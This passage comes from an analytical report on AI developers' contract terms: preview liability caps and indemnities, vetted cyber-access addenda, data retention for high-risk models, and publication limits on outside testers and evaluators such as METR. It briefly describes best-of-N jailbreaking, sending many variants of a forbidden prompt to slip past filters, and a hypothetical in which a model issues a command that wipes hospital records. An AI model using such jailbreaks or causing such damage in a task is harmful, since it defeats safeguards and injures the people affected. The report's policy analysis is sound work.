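The publisher loses somewhat less than this comparison suggests, because the ordinary indemnity has gaps. Anthropic does not cover a claim to the extent that it arises from the customer's inputs, the customer's changes to an output, or the combination of the output with other material. A textbook editor who rewrites an exercise, or pastes a rival's page into the prompt, may already have lost some or all of the protection. Anthropic also excludes uses that the customer knew, or reasonably should have known,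 would infringe. OpenAI's output indemnity has similar exclusions.

OpenAI and Google withdraw their indemnities from previews too. OpenAI's main contract exempts its output indemnity from any liability cap, so business customers who choose a beta service give up uncapped protection. Google offers two indemnities. According to Google Cloud, one covers claims about the data Google used to train its models, and the other covers claims about what the models produce. Google Cloud's list of covered services includes its Gemini, Imagen and Veo models when customers reach them through its developer interface, but only in their generally available versions. A customer who generates an infringing picture with a preview version would therefore lack the protection Google gives users of the generally available version of the same model.

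### Google's ban on production use

Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* restrict customers more than the other two developers' preview clauses do. Unless Google agrees otherwise in writing, a customer may use a generative preview only for evaluation and testing. The customer may not use the preview for commercial or production purposes or disclose its output to a third party.

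A retailer may let its staff test a preview model on old customer complaints and grade the replies. It may not let the model answer real customers, because that is production use and shows outputs to outsiders. An advertising agency may not show a client a draft image from the preview, even if nobody has paid for the image or published it.

Google has made large exceptions to these default rules. It currently exempts 15 preview models when customers use them through the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI), its cloud service for building on AI models. They include general-purpose models such as Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and others that generate images, music, speech or video, control robots, or forecast the weather. Google also exempts Co-Scientist, a system of AI agents that proposes research ideas, but users must still review, verify and meaningfully modify its suggestions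 before using them.

The version that Google Cloud last modified in September 2025 contained the ban but no list of exempt models. By 22 April 2026, Google Cloud had exempted 12 models. All 12 are still on the list, and Google has added Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, Gemini Robotics ER 2.0 and WeatherNext.

The exemption removes only the two restrictions on use. Google's other preview terms still apply, including the as-is clause, the $25,000 limit and the lack of indemnity. They also let Google change or discontinue a preview at any time without notice. A company can build and sell a product on Gemini 3.1 Pro with Google's permission, but it still carries nearly all the risk that Google's terms place on customers who use experimental products.

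The ban can protect people outside the contract, which a liability cap does not do. If the retailer never uses the preview with real customers, they cannot get bad advice from it. When Google exempts a model from the ban, it removes this protection, but its own exposure to the retailer stays almost the same.

### What six services promise consumers

A preview's terms look less unusual beside the terms for finished consumer products. Pandit and colleagues studied the consumer terms of six services from the perspective of a user in the European Union: two from large technology companies (Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot), two from outside the United States (Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, and China's DeepSeek), and two from prominent newer companies (ChatGPT and Claude). They left out business terms and did not study previews separately.

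The researchers saved the terms as they stood on 6 November 2025, a total of 21 documents, and wrote 59 questions about them, such as whether the provider promises accuracy. Four people worked in six different pairs, one for each service, and both members of each pair answered the questions. In 57 cases only one member reported a piece of information, and in 29 the two reported different things. An adjudicator with experience of legal terms then reread the documents and settled each case with the pair.

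Those 86 discrepancies amount to roughly a quarter of the answers, since there were 59 questions for each of six services. Copilot had 24 and DeepSeek had 23, but Le Chat, the only service with all its terms in one document, had two. Six services are too few to prove that scattered documents caused the disagreements. But if people with a list of questions and time to read disagreed this often, an ordinary customer has little chance of understanding the terms on a first reading.

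All six providers disclaimed any assurance of quality and reserved the right to change the service without notice, although they gave 30 days' notice of changes to the terms. None described the specific features a user would get.

All six could also suspend or cut off users whose outputs broke the rules, but none explained how users could keep their outputs within the rules. Pandit and colleagues think holding users responsible for outputs is unworkable, because the provider builds the model, runs the hidden filters and adds its own instructions to each request. A user whose request produces a forbidden answer can only reword the request and try again.

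Some terms were unique to one provider. DeepSeek applied only Chinese law, wherever the consumer lived, and let users train other models on its outputs. Mistral barred customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required them to.

For consumers, previews and finished products both come with an as-is clause. The more important differences are in business contracts, where a customer who moves to a preview can lose a large indemnity and most of the liability cap.

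### The developers' reasons and the case against them

In its business contract, OpenAI gives several reasons for refusing liability for beta services. Customers choose whether to use these services, which OpenAI may not support and may change at any time. They may also be less reliable than its finished services, and they have not been subject to the same security measures and audits. Anthropic gives a more general reason for its ordinary limits, calling them "an essential basis of the bargain", meaning that it agreed to supply the service on these terms because its exposure was limited.

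These reasons are persuasive when a customer really is testing. A company that tries a preview on copied data, with a person checking the results, can keep its losses small and stop whenever it likes. It also knows things the developer does not, such as whether the model can reach the payroll system. If the developer had to cover the losses from every careless experiment, it might offer fewer previews or charge more for them.

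The arguments for these terms are weaker when customers depend on previews for real work. Google invites this by exempting its main preview models from its ban on production use, and Anthropic discourages it less firmly than it used to. Customers have less choice about using previews than OpenAI's wording implies, because the newest abilities they need may be available only in a preview, and a preview can last a long time. OpenAI's point about security audits can also be used against it, because OpenAI decides which checks to skip and a customer cannot do them in its place.

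Pandit and colleagues criticise disclaimers more broadly, arguing that either AI services cannot reach a good enough standard, or providers use disclaimers to avoid duties they would otherwise have under EU consumer law. These are not the only possibilities, because a model can be very good on average while its developer remains unable to promise that any particular answer is right. The developer can still promise something short of perfection, as OpenAI does when it warrants to businesses that a finished service will match its documentation. A similar warranty for previews could be narrow, for instance that the developer has run certain security tests and will give a week's notice before withdrawing the model.

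The strongest case for changing the preview terms concerns copyright. A customer can reduce the risk of deleted files by keeping a preview away from live systems, but it cannot inspect the training data to see whose work the model might reproduce. The developer can better judge this copyright risk, which remains after a model becomes generally available. Pandit and colleagues also recommend that providers stop restricting how users use outputs they are responsible for. Google has moved in that direction by exempting 15 models from its ban, but it still withholds its copyright indemnity from customers who sell what those models produce.

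## What extra liability do vetted users of high-risk models accept?

A preview clause mainly reduces the developer's potential liability to its customer, but terms for vetted access can also increase the customer's liability to the developer, as OpenAI's Participant Addendum for cyber users does. Anthropic requires users of its strongest models to accept data retention, and members of its verification programmes to accept further terms that it has not published.

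### OpenAI's addendum, clause by clause

The addendum wording discussed below dates from 8 and 9 August 2026, just before OpenAI introduced the Daybreak tiers. The same English text appeared on OpenAI's Danish and Lithuanian application forms, the latter titled *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*. The addendum covers any model supplied through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which OpenAI now calls Daybreak, so the new name alone does not release a firm that accepted it. The general service terms that OpenAI updated on 13 November contain no Daybreak clause that would replace the addendum. OpenAI may have revised it for newer applicants, who should rely on the text in their own application.

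In the first clause, the firm warrants that its answers on the application form are correct "in all respects" and promises to report material changes. A false answer is a material breach, and so is failing to report in writing that any answer is out of date. The employee who submits the form vouches for it only to the best of their knowledge, after reasonable checks. The firm's own warranty has no such qualification, so an honest mistake could breach it. Under the May 2025 version of its main business contract, OpenAI could end the whole agreement if a customer did not cure a material breach within 30 days of notice, and any unpaid minimum spending commitment then fell due at once. A firm that neglects the form could therefore lose its ordinary OpenAI services too, though it would normally have time to correct the form first.

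The addendum allows only defensive, authorised work, including malware analysis, responsible disclosure of flaws and planning authorised attacks, as long as the activity does not "enable real-world harm". That condition depends on consequences that a tester cannot fully control. Suppose a tester reports a flaw to the software's maker and later publishes a demonstration of it, which criminals copy. OpenAI could argue that the work enabled real-world harm, and the tester could answer that the addendum allows responsible disclosure. OpenAI's current summary of its Cyber Abuse Policy supports the tester's position, because it describes dual-use work as abuse when someone does it maliciously or without proper authorisation.

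Approved credentials are the firm's account ID, its API keys and the IDs of particular users. Only personnel with a valid need may use them, and the firm may not share or sell access without OpenAI's written consent. If the firm reasonably suspects misuse, it must tell OpenAI immediately. The firm is responsible for its credentials, with no exception for theft.

Besides suspending a firm without a refund, OpenAI may demand more documents or impose new conditions whenever it thinks this necessary to protect its services or its business. Under the May 2025 contract, OpenAI could suspend ordinary customers only if the law required it, if they broke the rules, or to deal with a security emergency, and it had to make reasonable efforts to warn them and restore service promptly. The addendum contains none of these protections, so a firm could lose the model while responding to an attack, even if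 it had done nothing wrong.

The last clause, the indemnity, also requires the firm to defend OpenAI against third-party claims that arise from use of the approved credentials in breach of the addendum. It covers "any use" of the credentials, so on a literal reading the firm pays even if a thief stole a well-protected key. Government bodies that cannot lawfully agree to an indemnity are exempt, but their private contractors are not. Contractors may use government access only for the approved government work, so a contractor that used it to check its own office network would breach the addendum.

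An uncapped indemnity is not entirely new. OpenAI's May 2025 contract already required customers to indemnify the company over use that broke the contract, and exempted indemnities from the liability cap. A newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), and the cap clause that ConductAtlas archived in July keeps the exemption.

The bigger change is in the sentence after the indemnity, under which the main contract's limits on the customer's liability do not apply to the addendum. Those limits also restrict what OpenAI can claim for its own losses, such as the cost of investigating a misused account. Without them, a firm that breaks the addendum can owe OpenAI the full amount of those losses, and possibly lost profits. The sentence does not exempt government bodies, and it leaves OpenAI's own liability to the firm capped.

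Large customers can lose protection they negotiated. The addendum also overrides the liability limits in a signed enterprise agreement, which it treats as the main contract. If a bank had negotiated a $10 million cap on what it can owe OpenAI, its security team would give up that cap for Daybreak work by submitting the application form. The form does include a confirmation that the person submitting it has the authority and internal approvals to do so.

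### A misused key and a $5 million award

Suppose a security firm has paid OpenAI $60,000 in fees over the past year. The firm gives a contractor an approved key to test a client's network. The contractor instead uses it to break into a hospital that never authorised a test. The hospital sues OpenAI and wins $5 million. OpenAI also spends $800,000 investigating the incident and notifying other customers.

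The firm must reimburse the $5 million, even if it knew nothing about the attack. OpenAI can also claim its own $800,000 as damages for breach of the addendum. The addendum does not define "personnel", so OpenAI might also argue that the contractor was an outsider and that giving him the key was itself a breach.

Now suppose the hospital is the client and has authorised the test. The contractor keeps to the agreed limits, but the model produces a faulty command that wipes patient records, and the hospital again wins $5 million from OpenAI. The addendum's indemnity does not cover the award because nobody used the credentials in breach of the addendum.

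| Loss | Owed by the firm under the ordinary contract | Owed by the firm under the addendum |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's $5 million award after the contractor misuses the key | $5 million | $5 million |
| OpenAI's own $800,000 in costs after the misuse | At most $60,000, unless the firm was grossly negligent or acted wilfully | Up to $800,000 |
| Hospital's $5 million award after a model error in permitted use | Disputed | Nothing |

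The last row matters because the ordinary contract still applies alongside the addendum. The May 2025 version also required customers to indemnify OpenAI for claims related to "Customer Content", even if they had broken no rule. Its section on customer content deals with outputs as well as inputs, so OpenAI could argue that the faulty command belonged to the firm. The firm could reply that the hospital's claim is about a defect in the model. To remove the doubt, the firm would need a clause that expressly excludes model errors from the indemnity.

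The indemnity matters only if OpenAI owes the hospital something. If the hospital sues the firm instead, nothing in the firm's contract with OpenAI limits what the hospital can recover. The firm could try to recover its loss from OpenAI after a model error, but it would get at most $60,000, or nothing if the model counted as a preview.

Anthropic's ordinary terms lead to a similar result when someone misuses a key. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* includes the August 2025 version, which requires customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud to indemnify Anthropic, without a cap, over use that violates its Usage Policy. This copy reduces the obligation to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own wilful misconduct, lawbreaking or breach of the agreement, an exception that OpenAI's addendum lacks. Anthropic's indemnity also covers the customer's inputs but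 doesn't mention outputs, so a customer would have a better defence in the case of the wiped records.

Anthropic's programme rules might also have kept the key away from the contractor. Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply for Red Team Access itself. An approved organisation may add only people on the team named in its application. These rules place responsibility on the tester's employer, which is usually best able to supervise the work.

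### Data retention as a condition of access

Some businesses arrange zero data retention, under which the developer does not store their prompts and outputs. Anthropic's Service Specific Terms override that arrangement, and any other promise the company has made about retention, for what it calls Covered Models. Customers who use these models agree that Anthropic may store their inputs and outputs and review them for safety. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six: Mythos and Fable in versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Fable is generally available, so the condition applies to ordinary business customers as well as vetted users.

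By default, Anthropic keeps the data for at least 30 days and then deletes it automatically. It can keep data longer for a safety investigation or where the law requires. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the rule by citing attacks that are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. A filter that examines each prompt separately can miss the pattern.

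Automated systems check the stored data. Anthropic's staff cannot read it by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation the systems have flagged, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. A company using Anthropic's own platform can turn on retention for one workspace and keep zero retention in the others. For customers of Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the stored data stays with the cloud provider.

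Anthropic has relaxed its position during 2026. In April, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, the application form for the Cyber Verification Program, turned away organisations with zero data retention. The rule for Covered Models followed on 9 June. By September, as Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported, businesses had complained that the policy made it hard to use the best models with sensitive information. There are now two main exceptions:

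- Eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention in their own internal applications for a limited time. Anthropic may change or withdraw this option, including in response to misuse.
- Eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program who already have zero retention can keep it for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic. This covers internal work. A member that builds a defensive product for outside customers must leave retention on.

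Both are stopgaps until Anthropic finishes introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it planned to roll out in phases from autumn 2026. The system will run automated safety checks on data that stays in cloud storage the customer controls.

OpenAI treats zero retention separately from Daybreak approval. It says a project with zero retention needs a system called Private Safety Processing to use GPT-6 Cyber. Willing describes this system as a way to monitor for misuse without keeping prompts and outputs.

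A cloud provider can add its own terms. Google Cloud applies Anthropic's Covered Models clause to Claude customers on its platform. Customers who want to use the Cyber Verification Program there must also share data with Anthropic and accept Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, which amends their main contract with Google. Google tells administrators how to stop employees from accepting the addendum, presumably because anyone with the right account permission could otherwise accept it for the whole company.

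Retention also affects who can prove what after an accident. In the hospital example, stored prompts could show whether the contractor asked for an attack or the model made a mistake. But a lawsuit may be filed long after the 30 days end, so a careful firm keeps its own logs. Storing prompts is also risky because they may describe flaws that the firm's clients have not yet repaired. If the firm has promised those clients to keep such details confidential, using a Covered Model could break that promise. Anthropic's ordinary indemnity covers only intellectual property claims, so it would not pay for the resulting dispute.

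### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic's Service Specific Terms require members of its access programmes to accept any additional programme terms before they get access. Applicants to the Cyber Verification Program read and accept those terms in an online portal, where they can download a copy. A company that wants to use the programme to serve its own clients must also accept a Cyber Defender Partner Addendum. Anthropic has not published either document, so outsiders cannot tell whether either one requires an indemnity as broad as OpenAI's.

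Anthropic's instructions reveal a few of the terms. Members who serve clients without approval violate the terms and can lose access. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies, while OpenAI can act without any violation. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email that one applicant received on 2 September, limits the approval to the uses the applicant had described and warns of continued monitoring. Ransomware development and mass data theft remain blocked. The email contains no liability terms, but a lawyer would not expect to find them in an approval notice.

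Even less is known about the agreements that Glasswing's partners signed. They evidently restricted what partners could share, because Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reported on 18 May that Anthropic was changing its position on sharing. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the company had adapted the terms as the programme matured. Neither report says whether partners indemnify Anthropic or what either side can recover if the model damages a partner's systems. Anthropic's standard $1,000 limit for previews is weak evidence of the partners' terms, since companies as large as Microsoft and JPMorganChase can usually negotiate their own contracts. A small open-source project may have signed quite different terms. OpenAI's individually negotiated enterprise agreements are also private.

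### Does unlimited liability make users more careful?

The argument for unlimited liability is that the firm decides who gets access keys. It can check a contractor's background, restrict what each key can access, and notice when someone works at odd hours, while OpenAI sees only the requests it receives. If the firm's liability were capped at a year's fees, it would have little financial reason to pay for these precautions.

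Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone misuses the firm's key and causes $5 million in harm. A monitoring tool that costs $10,000 a year and halves that chance would prevent an average of $25,000 of harm a year, so it is worth buying. If the firm's liability were capped at $60,000, the tool would reduce its average liability payments by only $300 a year. With unlimited liability, the tool would reduce them by the full $25,000, provided the firm could pay a $5 million bill.

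Many small firms could not pay the hospital's $5 million award. If a firm has only $1 million to lose, the tool saves it $5,000 a year on average, which is less than the tool costs. OpenAI would bear the other $4 million unless insurance covered it. Unlimited liability therefore gives the strongest incentive to large companies, which are also more likely to have such controls already. The owners of a small firm may buy the tool anyway because they fear bankruptcy, but they may also decide not to apply, and the programme would then lose a careful defender. A criminal who lies on the form is unlikely to worry about an indemnity, so OpenAI has to rely on vetting and monitoring to stop them.

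OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* offers cheaper access to nonprofits, open-source maintainers and organisations that run critical infrastructure. The credits reduce what a nonprofit pays to use the models but do not limit what it could owe after a breach. A small team also has less power than a bank to negotiate a different addendum.

The indemnity is hardest to defend when a thief uses a stolen key. A firm that has followed every security rule and reported the theft at once can do little more, yet it still owes the full amount. OpenAI can detect unusual requests and shut off the key, but it has less reason to invest in doing so if someone else pays for the harm. Capping the firm's liability in such cases would preserve most of the deterrent. The cap could exclude firms that ignored the required controls, delayed their report or took part in the attack. OpenAI's main contract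 similarly removes its cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. A rule based on fault would cause more disputes about what happened, but OpenAI already verifies the security setup of GPT-6 Cyber users, so it would have some of the evidence about those users before any theft.

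## What may outside testers and early users publish?

An outsider who finds a dangerous fault in an unreleased model may need the developer's permission to tell anyone else. Some contracts require written approval before each publication. Others let testers publish their own conclusions but allow the developer to remove the supporting evidence. People who test a public model without an invitation usually haven't signed a confidentiality agreement, but the developer can still close their accounts or sue them.

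### OpenAI's terms for researchers and assessors

The safety researchers who applied in December 2024 to test o3-mini and other forthcoming models accepted a few terms in addition to OpenAI's ordinary business contract. They could not train any model on the outputs, distill OpenAI's models (train a new model to imitate an existing one), or try to extract its technology. OpenAI could use any feedback they chose to give without restriction, so it did not have to pay or credit them.

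Some of these bans cover legitimate safety work. For example, a researcher might want to train a small classifier on a model's deceptive answers so that it can recognise similar ones. The terms, read literally, forbade this because the classifier would be a model trained on another model's outputs.

The early access terms neither permit nor forbid publication. They also don't protect researchers from being sued by OpenAI if they break a rule by accident, or from having their accounts closed if their test prompts look like abuse. OpenAI could also withdraw a model without notice, which could leave a researcher unable to finish a study already under way.

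OpenAI has since disclosed its publication rules for a different group, the organisations it engages to assess models before launch. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from these organisations' contracts, but OpenAI does not present the excerpts as a replacement for the 2024 terms. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and may use their findings for non-commercial research and publication only after OpenAI has reviewed the text and approved it in writing.

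Under the contracts, confidential information includes any model that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the planned publication date, the model's outputs, and whatever the assessor created or discovered by using it. Each version of a model counts separately. If an assessor finds a fault in a test version in October and OpenAI launches a repaired version in November, the finding still concerns a non-public version, and the assessor needs permission to publish it. GPT-6 Cyber would probably count as non-public for as long as OpenAI restricts it.

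Another excerpt names the parties differently, so it apparently comes from a different agreement. It ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. That is a long time in this field. OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra two years after it invited researchers to test o3-mini.

OpenAI describes its review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and assessors including METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have published reports after passing it. But the publication clause does not limit OpenAI to those two grounds or set a deadline for its review. The published reports can't show how often OpenAI refused approval or asked for changes, because a refused report would not be published.

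### The Glasswing confidentiality terms

Secrecy about security flaws affects people beyond the tester and the developer, because many organisations may run the same faulty software. Anthropic's first Glasswing partners signed agreements with confidentiality terms to get access to Claude Mythos Preview.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to object to part of the non-disclosure agreement that partners had to sign. He had learned that it stopped them from sharing any information about critical flaws with other organisations, and he asked Anthropic to nullify that part. He argued that a large hospital with access to Mythos should be able to warn smaller hospitals that rely on similar software and may never get access themselves. The Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer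 Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026) reproduces the letter.

In the week before 18 May, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally disclose their involvement and share findings, tools and code at their discretion. According to Reuters, partners could now inform other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the media and the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure norms, under which a software maker usually gets time to fix a flaw before others describe it.

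Gottheimer released his letter on 18 May, along with a statement praising Anthropic for acting on it. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* notes that Anthropic had already told partners about the change. The published letter is undated, so it is hard to tell whether it prompted the change or reached Anthropic after the decision.

Anthropic disputes part of Gottheimer's description. A spokesperson told Reuters that there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA" and that partners themselves had asked for confidentiality at the outset, because they wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and worried that attackers would target them. The denial of a specific NDA is mostly about terminology, since a confidentiality clause in a larger agreement can bind a partner just as firmly.

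The second part is more persuasive. A power company has good reason to keep quiet about unrepaired flaws in its own systems, and that justifies stopping Anthropic and other partners from revealing the company's secrets. It is a much weaker reason to stop the company from warning others about a flaw it found itself. Outsiders cannot check whether the unpublished agreements went as far as Gottheimer believed.

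The change mattered most for organisations outside the programme. JPMorganChase, the only bank among the named launch partners, could now formally pass its findings to community and regional banks, according to American Banker. Some findings reached the public anyway through repairs. Mozilla disclosed in May that Mythos had found 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, all repaired in a version released on 21 April. A software maker can protect its own users this way without breaching confidentiality. A bank that finds a flaw in a supplier's product depends on the supplier to fix it, and other customers may need a warning in the meantime.

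Gottheimer also asked OpenAI to let members of its cyber programme share serious findings. OpenAI's August addendum permits responsible disclosure, which covers a report to the software's maker. A firm that wanted to warn other users first would have a weaker case under that wording.

### The Sora protest

In 2024 OpenAI gave artists early access to Sora, its unreleased video generator. *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (Goldman, 2024) reported on 26 November that some of them had shared their access publicly to protest what they considered exploitation. They addressed an open letter to "corporate AI overlords". According to Data Phoenix, the group included at least two members of the early access programme, and its web page let anyone generate ten-second clips.

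The protesters' first complaint was that hundreds of artists were testing for bugs and giving feedback without pay for a company worth $150 billion. Tech.co, which put the group at around 20 artists, reports that they thought the chance of a film screening was poor compensation for the publicity OpenAI gained. They also objected that OpenAI had to approve any Sora output before an artist could circulate it widely, and that only selected artists would get a screening.

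OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary. According to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), the company said artists did not have to give feedback or even use the tool, and that their only duties were to use it responsibly and keep confidential details private.

This answers the complaint about labour better than the one about approval. An artist who joins voluntarily may still object to letting a company decide which of their films the public can see. A developer that approves each clip can also let the impressive ones through and hold back the failures, which affects what everyone else learns about the model. OpenAI did have a reason for caution, since a realistic video can mislead people who don't yet know that a tool can make one. Google similarly bans users of some previews from disclosing outputs.

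The protest page was online for about three hours. The artists had shared access to Sora, not the model itself, so OpenAI could end the leak by turning off that access. It apparently did this for all early users, including those who had no part in the protest.

### What independent evaluators negotiate

Organisations that specialise in assessing AI can bargain over terms that an individual artist or researcher can only accept or refuse. They negotiate how much they can see, how long they have, what the developer may remove from their report, and who decides whether to publish it.

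METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has worked under several such arrangements. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a one-month pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It wrote a private report for each company. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies then chose which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control.

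Later in the year METR got longer and closer access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens.

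Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that six METR evaluators could publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto. But Anthropic kept the right to remove any non-public information from the text. Anthropic described the evaluators' access as employee-like when it announced the arrangement in October.

| | OpenAI's contract excerpts, 2025 | METR's pilot with four developers, early 2026 | METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 |
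|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Early versions of models, in some cases with fewer safeguards or with visible reasoning | Most capable internal models, raw reasoning, non-public evidence | Internal data and staff interviews |
| Time | Not stated | One month | Just over eleven weeks |
| Developer's control | Written approval before publication | Approval for disclosing non-public evidence | Right to redact any non-public information |
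| What readers learn about missing evidence | No guarantee in the excerpts | METR flags any redaction that mattered to its conclusions | METR may disclose that Anthropic redacted material and whether its findings depended on it |

Anthropic made extensive use of its right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions. METR could still publish its main finding, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. It also reported that it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

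METR's right to disclose the redactions changes how readers should treat the report. If an evaluator relies on ten pieces of evidence and the developer removes the best six, readers who don't know this will judge the conclusion by the remaining four. They may find it poorly supported, or may think the evaluator had nothing better. If they know about the redactions, they can see that accepting the conclusion partly means trusting the evaluator's judgement of the missing six.

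METR gave readers some reason for that trust by publishing a disagreement with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared on the same day under the same redaction terms. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but it thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then, a view that a developer with a veto might have blocked.

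However, trust is a poor substitute for evidence that experts could interpret differently. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure about it. Other specialists, who cannot see the redacted data, might have reached a different estimate from it.

Anthropic justified the redactions by saying the information could accelerate other AI developers. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues more generally that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors or, like details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A company worried about a dangerous race has reason not to publish methods that would speed up its rivals. A company that cared only about profit would also want to hide those methods, so outsiders can't infer the motive from the redactions.

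Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions in November. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that this makes it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. One compromise would be to show the same evidence to a second evaluator under the same terms. Rivals would learn nothing new, and readers would have two independent judgements to compare.

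Evaluators with close access must also keep secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, including which developer made it, and they discuss it by codename. An evaluator that leaked information would probably lose its access, so even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

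Payment can add to that pressure. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline. It never makes payment depend on the result. According to *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic agreed to pay the consultancy Accenture at least $1 billion over five years in an arrangement that includes embedded evaluators. Anthropic itself wrote that the money for such work should come from pooled or government sources, which do not yet exist.

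OpenAI's plan for earlier testing was much vaguer. On 12 September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish their findings. Ten days later OpenAI announced that outside groups would assess models during training as well as before launch. It was in talks with METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, but it named no partner and set no access terms. Evaluators might work in OpenAI's offices for the most sensitive assessments.

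Earlier testing could let an evaluator catch a problem while OpenAI can still change the model easily. It would also make the publication clause more important, because nearly everything an evaluator saw during training would concern versions that are never released, and the 2025 excerpts treat findings about those versions as confidential. If OpenAI kept that wording, evaluators would need its approval to publish almost any of their results. Keeping Altman's promise therefore requires a different contract, perhaps one closer to METR's with Anthropic.

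### A safe harbour for uninvited research

Many researchers test public models through ordinary accounts, without any arrangement with the developer. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that AI companies discourage this work by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate safety flaws. A developer's filters can flag safety testing as misuse, as they can with defensive security work.

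A safe harbour is an advance promise not to punish research done in good faith and within stated rules. It reverses the usual liability terms because the developer gives up claims against the user. A complete safe harbour would cover account bans as well as lawsuits, since a researcher who loses their account cannot finish the study. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) then offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. It urged policymakers to make a safe harbour a top priority.

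Traditional security researchers already have some protection. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would stop seeking charges against good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, set out to build on that policy for AI, including research into unintended behaviour that is not a conventional security flaw (CyberScoop). On 20 January 2026 it launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which gives organisations a standard text for authorising AI testing and promising legal protection (HackerOne, 2026).

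A safe harbour protects a researcher only if the company whose system they test has adopted it, and it is unclear which frontier developers have. Bug bounties cover some of the remaining cases. OpenAI invites hackers acting in good faith to report vulnerabilities in its systems and rewards useful reports. That invitation clearly covers someone who finds a way into other customers' accounts, but it may not cover someone who shows that a model encourages self-harm, since that is a safety problem but not a break-in.

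The main difficulty with a safe harbour is deciding who is acting in good faith. HackerOne excludes extortion from its older safe harbour for security research, advises researchers to ask before doing anything borderline, and refers disputes to common best practices. Security researchers have had decades to develop those practices, but AI safety researchers agree less on basic questions, such as how many dangerous answers they need to collect to prove that a safeguard fails, or whether to publish the prompt that defeated it.

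A successful AI test can also create a danger, because a researcher who gets a model to produce working instructions for making a pathogen then has those instructions. A criminal could also claim to have been doing research. Developers could reduce these risks by limiting the safe harbour to researchers who report to them first, keep dangerous outputs private and wait a fixed time before publishing. Requiring permission before each test would be safer, but it would let a developer turn away its critics, which is much of what the safe harbour is supposed to prevent.

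A developer's promise of protection does not bind others. A prosecutor could still bring charges, and a person harmed by a published method could still sue. This is one argument for putting the protection in law, although a statute would also have to define good faith, which is difficult.

### When a court struck down a ban on publishing tests

Contractual bans on publishing test results are much older than frontier AI. Network Associates, which sold McAfee antivirus software, put a notice on its disks and website barring customers from publishing reviews or benchmark results without its consent. New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued in 2002. CRN's *Judge Orders Network Associates To Drop Speech Ban* reports that he argued the ban infringed free speech and the right to fair use under copyright law.

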